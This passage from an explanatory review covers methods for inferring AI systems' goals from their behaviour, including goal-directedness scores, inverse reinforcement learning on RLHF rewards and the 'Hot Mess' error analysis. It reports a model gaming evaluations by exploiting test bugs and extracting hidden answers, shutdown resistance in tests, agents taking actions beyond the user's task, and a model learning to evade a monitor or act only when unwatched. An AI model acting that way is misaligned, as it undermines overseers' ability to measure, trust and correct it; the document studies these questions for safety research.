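- It raises β if the agent earns more utility than this policy, and lowers β if it earns less.
- It raises the utility of squares that the agent visits more often than the policy does, and lowers the utility of squares it visits less often.

In the first experiment, the agents chose a fixed share of their moves at random and otherwise made the best move. The table also includes the score of an optimal agent from the second experiment.

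| Share of random moves | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, as they should. In the first row, the algorithm scored below 37.8 even though it could have selected a utility function close to the true one. It can get stuck on a suboptimal answer, so its result is only a lower bound.

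The second row is more surprising because making only 10% of moves random cuts the score for the true reward by more than nine tenths and the other score by about a quarter. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It probably arises because these agents are as likely to make a mistake that loses a lot of reward as one that loses little, while the maximum-entropy model assigns a low probability to large losses.

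Suppose an agent faces two choices, one with a utility gap of 10 between the options and one with a gap of 1, and takes the better option 95% of the time in both. The single β that best fits both choices is about 0.42, which predicts that the agent will take the better option 98% of the time in the first choice and 60% in the second. The agent scores 0.64 on its true utility function but 0.99 on a false one that makes the two gaps equal. An observer who picked the utility function with the highest score would therefore get the agent's priorities wrong.

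In the second experiment, every agent was optimal, and the goal covered one to four squares. The score for the true reward was 37.8 with one square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. MacDermott and colleagues explain that an easier goal provides less evidence because more policies do well on it.

The score with unknown utilities stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the true one does. An observer who accepted that function would wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't want the other goal squares, so the agent would have a hidden goal even though it made no mistakes.

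### What the observer chooses to measure

The score also depends on which outcomes the observer records. In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right with equal probability, and can smell which side the cheese is on. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 if the observer records whether it gets the cheese. The same mouse scores 0 if the observer records only whether it goes left or right, because it goes each way half the time.

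Recording too much causes the opposite problem. If the utility function can depend on the agent's own actions, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score, whatever it does. The full-rationality explanation of the cake habit works the same way. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model on the text it produces.

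Systematic errors can look like random ones. Suppose a mouse always finds the cheese when it is on the left, but chooses at random when it is on the right. It gets the cheese 75% of the time and scores 0.13, the same as a mouse that makes random mistakes a quarter of the time wherever the cheese is. The agent at the fork with γ = 0.4, which took the larger delayed reward 45% of the time, scores 0.005 when total reward is taken as its goal. The best-fitting β is slightly negative, as if the agent preferred to earn less.

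A high score may also fail to separate an agent's ends from its means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if some intermediate variables block every connection between the agent's decisions and a target, including those through a common cause, the agent scores at least as highly for those variables as for the target. For instance, if the observer records where both the mouse and the cheese are, a mouse that wants cheese will also appear to want to stand where the cheese is. The mouse's position alone does not meet this condition, because the cheese's location affects both the mouse's move and whether it gets the cheese.

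The score covers only the situations the agent encounters, so two policies that differ only in the first move may reach different parts of the environment and get very different scores. Calculating the score also requires running other policies in the same environment, so records of the agent's behaviour are not enough.

### Is there a fact about what the agent wants?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

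Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are weak objections to MEG. If the maze contains no cheese, they argue, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and every move leads into it. In such cases every policy earns the same utility, so the only maximum-entropy policy is uniform choice and every agent scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the MEG paper's proof may cover some of these cases, but object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues' account of the measure answers this objection, because they treat the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

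Their objection about the level of detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, some ingredient of it, or to stop being hungry. Each description can be split further, and the observer has to decide where to stop. This is a practical problem, since the narrower description scored higher than the true one in the experiment with larger goals. The observer could distinguish some of these goals by testing the mouse in new situations, for example by replacing the cheese with another food, but only after thinking of the alternatives.

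Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that can smell the same cheese and watch each other move. If one turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MEG treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment, and methods that model both mice quickly come to require too much computation. This limits where MEG can be used, but they acknowledge that a quantity may still exist even if it is hard to compute.

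The two papers disagree less than the second one's title suggests. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings, but would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many agents. The score has a definite value once an observer has fixed the environment, the variables and the utility function, but it is still an open question whether those choices match anything in the agent.

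### Recovering a language model's training reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (*Insights from the Inverse*, 2024) tried to recover the reward function used to train language models. They used RLHF to make two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, produce less toxic text. An automatic toxicity classifier supplied the reward, so the researchers could compare it with the one they inferred through IRL.

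The method was maximum-margin IRL rather than a Boltzmann model. It looks for a reward function that scores non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the original model by a clear margin, with a double penalty for ranking a pair the wrong way round. It has no β and gives no probability that the trained model will make a mistake. The main test was also designed to use perfect demonstrations, with toxic sentences representing the model before RLHF and non-toxic ones representing it afterwards.

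The paper reports that the inferred reward functions matched people's toxicity labels 84% of the time for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The error rates on 500 test sentences in its appendix imply lower figures of 75% and 85%.

For the larger model, the inferred reward function agreed with the true one on 72% of the test sentences. Calling every sentence non-toxic would have produced 64% agreement. The inferred function classed about 303 of the 500 sentences as toxic, compared with about 179 for the true one. It matched people's labels better than it matched the reward function it was supposed to recover. This would be a serious problem for an auditor, who needs to find where the training reward departs from what people want.

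Retraining the original models on the inferred rewards gave results similar to the first round of RLHF. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the smaller model's rate of toxic output was 12.4% before RLHF, 6.7% after training on the true reward and 6.2% after training on the inferred one. For the larger model, the rates were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. Training on the true reward had barely changed the larger model's rate, so matching that result was an easy test.

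The method failed when the original RLHF had been too weak to change the model's text much, because it assumes that the "after" text is better than the "before" text, and there was almost no difference to learn from. The reward function inferred from the smaller model classified every test sentence as non-toxic, and the one inferred from the larger model identified only 18% of the toxic ones. Training the smaller model with the failed reward function raised its rate of toxic output to 16.5%, higher than before any RLHF.

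Even the successful runs left the reward ambiguous. Eight reward functions from different stages of one run classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits a task, but it leaves an observer with too little evidence to identify the reward the model was trained on.

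### Later work on inferring training rewards

A year later, several of the same researchers addressed that ambiguity in *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025). They used Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann formula for pairs, with a fixed β, to infer a probability distribution over reward functions, and updated it after each of five rounds of data. They also tested larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and a second training objective, helpfulness. On helpfulness, the inferred reward ranked about 73% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

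The reward function inferred from the first round alone was unsafe to use. A model trained on it avoided toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or breaking off abruptly. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, without these faults. The distribution also narrowed from round to round, which Bou and colleagues take as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. But a narrow distribution may be centred on the wrong answer, and the observer who assumed the wrong discount factor also became more certain with more data.

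In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) focus on the pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They report that this recovers the training incentives better than treating all pairs alike.

A larger change is in the behavioural model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, allow for the habits that a language model had before RLHF:

P_trained(a) ∝ P_original(a) × exp(βR(a)).

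Suppose the original model gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80% of the time, and after RLHF it gives each half the time. The ordinary Boltzmann formula ignores the original model, so an observer who uses it would infer from the even split that the two answers have equal reward. The new formula accounts for the original model and gives β(R_A − R_B) = ln 4, because RLHF quadrupled the odds of A.

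To estimate R, Beigi and colleagues trained a network to pick the trained model's answer out of a set whose other answers came from the original model. They tested this with five known reward models and a 7-billion-parameter language model. The inferred and true rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. When two answers were compared, both rewards were higher for the same answer 84% to 88% of the time.

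Beigi and colleagues then trained new models on the inferred rewards. GPT-4 compared the new models' answers with those of the models trained on the true rewards, and preferred the new models' answers 46% to 49% of the time, close to an even split. A method that copies the trained model's preferences without estimating a separate reward did slightly better. As with the program that imitated people crossing a road, reproducing behaviour is weak evidence that the observer has found the goal behind it.

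This method can find flaws in a training reward, such as a preference for long answers. Beigi and colleagues split the inferred reward into many features and looked for ones that contributed unusually heavily to bad answers with high rewards. In one test they found 22, which covered wordiness, repetition, needless caveats and padding. The search requires roughly 100 to 500 examples of the fault, so it is less useful for faults nobody has anticipated.

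The results are much stronger than those from 2024, but the test suits the method. Standard RLHF rewards a model for high scores and penalises it for diverging from the original model, and the best policy under that objective has exactly the form that Beigi and colleagues assume. A model trained another way might not fit that form.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, instructed GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to reach a marked square in a fully visible grid. The model made more mistakes as the grids grew larger and had more walls. Its instructions stayed the same, so an observer who inferred the strength of the model's goal from its accuracy would have mistaken greater difficulty for a weaker goal.

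The model's mistakes were also skewed towards useless keys rather than uniformly random. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still reached the goal in 99% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them. Of its wrong moves, 75% went towards the key. Some would go that way by chance, so a cleaner test is a grid with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs. Its success rate was 71%, compared with 76% in the same grid without a key, a difference that could easily be chance with about 100 runs of each.

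An observer who assumed that the model's errors were random could conclude that its goal was to get the key. The model might instead have misread the grid as containing a door, or it might collect keys out of habit, regardless of any goal.

Arghal and colleagues cite Rajcic and Søgaard's critique among their reasons for looking inside the model as well as at its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard had reported that a classifier given the raw weights of up to 1,000 simple networks could not identify which of two tasks each had learned. Arghal and colleagues instead trained small programs, called probes, to extract information from one model's internal activity while it worked. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. An observer can therefore judge a move against the model's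 internal map, which helps to separate a mistaken belief from a preference. However, the map doesn't explain why the model walks towards a useless key.

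## Language-model failures that allow several explanations

A detour to a useless key does little harm, but the same uncertainty about causes arises when an AI agent does real damage. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space and deletes a folder of files that it could have archived. Before the incident, an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent prefers deletion to archiving. The observer also assumes that, whichever option the agent prefers, its value exceeds the other's by ΔR, with βΔR = 3.

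If the agent knew about the archive tool, it would delete the files with probability 0.953 if it preferred deletion and 0.047 if it preferred archiving. Seeing the deletion then raises the probability that it prefers deletion from 5% to 51%. If the agent didn't know about the tool, deletion was its only option, so the probability stays at 5%. An observer who initially thinks the agent was equally likely to have known or not ends up at 9%. This is close to 5% because an agent that knew about the tool would probably have used it, so the deletion makes the observer 92% sure that the agent didn't know.

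Other assumptions about the agent change the answer too.

| What the observer assumes | Probability that the agent prefers deletion |
|---|---|
| It knew about the archive tool | 51% |
| It had an even chance of knowing | 9% |
| It did not know | 5% |
| It knew, but is more careless (βΔR = 1) | 13% |
| It knew, and three near-identical delete commands count as separate options | 28% |
| It knew, but looks only one step ahead | 6% |
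| It knew, but had the effects of the two commands the wrong way round | 0.3% |

In the row on planning, β is 1, archiving takes 1 unit of effort now, and keeping the files is worth 4 units later. An agent that looks only one step ahead counts the effort but not the benefit, so it deletes the files 73% of the time even though keeping them would be better. In the last row, the agent thinks the delete command stores files safely and the archive command destroys them. The deletion was probably an attempt to save the files, so it counts as evidence against a preference for deletion.

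An observer who relies on the first row when the agent didn't know about the tool will suspect the agent of a goal it probably lacks. The opposite mistake makes the observer miss a goal. If an agent that knew about the tool deletes files on three occasions, an observer should become 99.8% confident that it prefers deletion, but one who thinks the agent didn't know about the tool will stay at 5%.

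Watching for longer would not help the observer who gave even odds. If an agent that hasn't heard of the tool remains unaware of it, the probability is still 9% after three deletions. Telling the agent about the tool after the first deletion is more useful. If the agent then deletes files again, the probability rises to 66%, and if it archives them, the probability falls to 0.5%.

### Direct tests and borrowed conclusions

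The figures in the table follow from the Boltzmann formula, but the evidence that such errors mislead observers comes mostly from simulated agents and human participants. Freedman and colleagues' choice-set classes, for example, come from a simulated robot watching a simulated person. Researchers studying language models have mostly asked instead whether a formula of this kind can recover the reward that a developer used in training.

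*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applies the Boltzmann model to an agent's actions. It describes each state of the environment by the language model's average internal activity there, and assumes that the state's value is a weighted sum of those features. An action's value is that of the state it leads to. The paper then finds the weights that make the actions the language model took most probable. It fits one set of weights to activity from before the language model reasons and another to activity from afterwards.

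The paper interprets the fitted values as the agent's subjective values. Because the method explains each choice only by the next state, anything else that affects the choice also changes these values. If an agent tends to walk towards useless keys, the squares near a key will get high values whatever the cause. Fitting the Boltzmann model this way assumes that it is correct, so the fit cannot test it.

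There seems to be no controlled study of AI failures with known causes. Researchers could run one by hiding the archive tool from some agents, training others to prefer deletion, and checking which agents a Boltzmann observer misjudges. The claim that assuming the wrong choice set or planning horizon misleads observers of language models is therefore an inference from simulations and studies of people. The mathematics supports the claim, but nobody has measured how often these errors occur or how serious they are.

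*Epistemic Traps* (2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect false beliefs in AI systems. It models a system that learns about the world from the results of its actions and then takes the action that seems best. The system can consider only a limited class of world models, none of which matches reality, so it settles on the closest one. Its behaviour is rational given what it believes, and more experience of the same kind may not correct the belief. An observer who assumes that the system understands its environment could mistake a stable false belief for a stable preference.

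### Ability and effort

An agent may also fail because it doesn't make full use of abilities it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* measures this by comparing a model's performance on a task with the performance its abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (predicted − random).

Here "actual" is the model's average reward, "random" is the average reward for choosing at random, and "predicted" is the reward the model would get if it used its abilities fully. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's abilities should allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5. If a perfect builder could reach 17.5 cm, comparing the model with that builder would give 0.4, a score lowered by both lack of ability and lack of effort.

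The prediction comes from testing each ability separately. In the simplest task, a model gets three to five blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate a block's height, and record its errors. A simulation then adds errors of this size to the true heights and picks the two blocks that appear tallest. The prediction is the average height of the resulting towers over 10,000 simulations.

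In harder tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Some versions replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and added irrelevant Wikipedia text to 20% of the updates it received. No model completed these versions perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly for goal-directedness because they did about as well as expected from their separate abilities. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly but did no better than the other models on the full task, so they scored lower.

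Most of the eight models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building without doing so.

Measurement error could badly mislead a Boltzmann observer who assumes that the model has the correct heights. Suppose two blocks are 8 and 8.5 cm tall, and two models always pick the block that their measurements indicate is taller. A model that measures each block once will pick the taller one about 67% of the time, and a model that measures each nine times will do so about 90% of the time. The observer would fit βΔR = 0.7 to the first model and 2.2 to the second, and might wrongly conclude that the second gives height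 three times as much weight.

The score doesn't show why a model measures too little. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed well below the level its abilities predicted. Developers may also have trained models to give short answers and finish quickly. A model that weighed accuracy against speed could pursue its goals effectively and still get a low score, because the score counts only the goal in the prompt.

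The method also assumes that a model understands how the separate abilities fit together. The researchers usually found that it did, but in the tasks with two towers they had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thought of might not be the best. Poor planning could therefore explain part of a shortfall in such tasks. The tests took place in March and April 2025 and excluded reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

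### Mistaken maps and new environments

In the maze study by Arghal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B made the best move 97.3% of the time in 7 × 7 grids and 78.7% of the time in 15 × 15 grids. If each move were a choice between a right and a wrong option, an observer would fit βΔR = 3.6 for the small grids and 1.3 for the large ones.

Some simple habits, such as a tendency to move right, cannot explain the model's mistakes. Such a habit would have helped in some versions of the grid and hurt in others, but rotating or reflecting the grid, swapping its rows and columns, or exchanging the start and the goal made no significant difference to the model's performance.

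The value of β also depends on how the observer measures randomness. Once the model had finished reasoning, it gave its chosen action a probability close to 1, so Arghal and colleagues estimated its policy by running it ten times on each grid and counting its moves. The model looks much less reliable by this measure than by its own probabilities. An observer who used those probabilities would conclude that it almost never errs, and would treat a wrong move as strong evidence about its goal.

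Many of the mistakes were consistent with a false belief. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map that probes recovered from the model's internal activity. The share ranged from 88% in grids with few walls to 37% in the most crowded ones. Some of these matches may be coincidences, since a wrong move can happen to be right on an inaccurate map. Over all moves, 87% were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the recovered map, so the real grid explained the model's behaviour slightly better.

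Even an agent with accurate beliefs about one environment can be unpredictable in another. Bellot and colleagues consider an agent that always takes the action it thinks is best and knows exactly what each action leads to in the environment where the observer watches it. The observer knows the agent's goal but not how the agent thinks the world would respond to a change.

In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. In the record, 40% of patients have a particular blood pressure level, and the first treatment works for all of them while the second works for half. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who take another drug that brings everyone to this level. The first treatment looks better, but the record doesn't show how the other 60% of patients would respond at the new level.

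In the worst case for the first treatment, it fails for all of those patients and the second works for all of them. The first would then help 40% of patients overall, and the second 20% + 60% = 80%. In the best case for the first treatment, it would help everyone and the second only 20%. The system could have learned a world model in which the first treatment is better or one in which the second is, because both kinds fit everything it has seen, so an observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

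If 90% of the patients in the record already had this level, and the treatments worked for them at the same rates as before, the first treatment would help at least 90% of patients and the second at most 55%. The observer could then rule out the second treatment. Behaviour is a better guide to a new situation when the record contains many similar cases. An agent's record on disks with plenty of archive space may be a poor guide to what it would do when the archive is nearly full.

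### Errors that vary from run to run

One way to look for a goal behind a failure is to run the agent again and see whether it fails in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this with several language models, usually running each task at least 30 times. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between runs. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance. The paper associates bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal and variance with accidents.

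Suppose archiving the files counts as 1 and deleting them as 0, and an agent deletes them in a fraction p of runs. The squared bias is p², the variance is p(1 − p), and the total error is p. Error-incoherence, the variance divided by the total error, is therefore 1 − p, so for a single task with two outcomes it adds nothing to the error rate. Across many tasks, it also depends on how the failures are distributed. A model that always fails half of its tasks and never fails the rest scores 0, while a model that fails every task half the time scores 0.5.

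The tests covered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. In all these settings, variance made up a larger share of the error on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder tasks could explain this result, because models reason for longer on them. To check, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each science question and coding task into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had a higher share of variance, although the two halves were about equally successful. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers another explanation, which is that a long argument may be able to justify more of a question's possible answers than a short one. The pattern would then come from the questions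 and be weak evidence about the models.

As Qwen3 models became larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a synthetic test, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that searches for the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

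RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most experiments. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that it rose in two of the three settings in the main comparison. But neither of those two settings measures the mistakes a language model makes in ordinary use. One is a survey of people's opinions on how intelligent and coherent various machines, animals and organisations are, and the other is the synthetic test.

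RobertM also objects that a model whose total error is tiny and almost all variance could still have a dangerous goal. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a model would still be safer, because any wrong goal it pursued would be less likely to persist across runs or over time. He also says that a deceptive agent would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers don't want.

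This reply assumes that the agent causes the same outcome in all the runs that the observer combines, but an agent with a stable goal can still produce high variance. Suppose an agent wants to delete the files but does so only when it finds no sign of monitoring, which happens in 5% of runs. Its error-incoherence is 0.95, the same as that of an agent that wants to archive the files and makes a mistake in 5% of runs. The observer could distinguish the two by comparing monitored and unmonitored runs, but would first have to suspect that monitoring mattered.

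Bias doesn't show that an agent has a wrong goal, either. An agent that doesn't know about the archive tool deletes the files in every run, so its error-incoherence is 0. RobertM makes a similar point about the synthetic test, where small networks had high bias because they lacked ability. The same confusion arises in the Boltzmann model, which attributes consistent behaviour to the agent's rewards and inconsistent behaviour to noise.

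Hägele and colleagues have since narrowed their claims. In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they measured, and the revised paper replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that even this quantity combines at least three mechanisms with different causes and remedies.

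The measure is still useful for deciding how to reduce errors. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced variance roughly in proportion to the number of attempts and left bias unchanged. Averaging works for multiple-choice questions, but an agent can't average an irreversible action, such as deleting files, with later attempts.

### When cheating hides ability

An agent's aims can also make it hard to measure what it can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other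 public model it had tested with the same set-up.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Suppose a model solves four tasks out of ten honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if the observer ignores the tasks where it cheated. The model's honest success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, because nobody knows how many of those three tasks it could have solved without cheating. An observer who ignores them assumes they are as hard as the others. For GPT-5.6 Sol, ignoring the cheating attempts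 also left METR without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

An observer who assumed the model could only work honestly would interpret a disqualified attempt as a lack of ability. The cheating suggests that the model was pursuing a high score, but METR notes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can also affect how often models cheat. METR relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

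*No More, No Less* (2026) separates ability from obedience more directly by testing agents that work through a computer's command line. During a task, the agents come across useful cues as well as distractors, which are instructions the user's task doesn't call for. An agent that uses the cue and also follows the distractor has shown it can do the task, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for the extra action.

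Many agents completed the user's task but also took extra actions. GPT-5.5 had the highest task capability but a comparatively low score for keeping to the task, while Claude Opus 4.7's two scores were much closer together. These results fit two explanations for the extra actions. An agent may think the user wants it to follow every instruction it finds, or it may understand the limits of the task and ignore them.

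### Unclear instructions in shutdown tests

Observers have also disagreed about whether language models that sometimes resisted a shutdown while working on a task in tests were trying to preserve themselves. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model resisted in a misguided attempt to finish what it saw as its main task. The resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

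*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. It found that the strength and clarity of the instruction affected how often models resisted shutdown, and that models differed greatly. The effect of unclear wording doesn't settle what the models' goals were.

Suppose β is 1 and staying on is worth 2 to an agent. The agent resists 73% of the time when a vague instruction makes compliance worth 1, but only 2% of the time when a clear instruction makes compliance worth 6. Both rates are the same whether the agent values staying on for its own sake or only as a way to finish the task. The drop in resistance is therefore evidence that the motive is weaker than the clear instruction, but it doesn't identify the motive.

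A critic in the discussion of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* similarly argues that a model may recognise that avoiding shutdown would help with many goals but not find this a strong enough reason to disobey a clear instruction. According to the reply, there is a difference between a narrow motive, which concerns only the current task, and a general one, and there is little evidence of the general motive in this case. Letting the model finish its task before the shutdown could separate the two, because an agent that cares only about finishing would then have no reason to resist.

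### Judging a failure from the agent's reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, which gives observers evidence they rarely have about people. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misbehaviour by AI agents, uses this reasoning to assess whether an agent understood its situation. If the agent understood and still misbehaved, the failure suggests a problem with its values. If it understood only part of the situation, the cause may be a lack of ability, or the written reasoning may not reflect how the agent decided.

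*ConflictBench* (2026) has a judge decide whether an agent failed because of its values or its abilities. An agent that sincerely tries to help but miscalculates or misunderstands its environment counts as having the right values. But the judge's instructions also classify a failure as one of values if the agent's final action directly caused the harm. An agent that tries to archive files but deletes them because it confused the two commands meets both conditions. A judge who gave priority to the second would attribute a failure caused by a false belief to bad values.

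Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why labels of deception are often uncertain. Their example is a model that summarises loan applications for another copy of itself, which decides whether to approve them. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised explicit mentions of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal the information, or it may have acquired a habit of writing this way without considering the monitor.

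They recommend testing such explanations by changing what the model believes and seeing whether its behaviour changes. They use the analogy of a dog that whines at the door because it wants to play outside. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably learned that whining opens doors and isn't trying to deceive anyone. Similarly, a loan model that was trying to fool the monitor might change its summaries if it believed nobody was checking them, whereas a model acting out of habit would probably keep writing them the same way.

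This is harder with language models because a prompt can change what a model appears to believe as well as what it says. So a statement that contradicts the model's earlier answers may be honest in its new context. Smith and colleagues consider written reasoning a sound basis for labelling current models, but doubt it will be enough for future ones.
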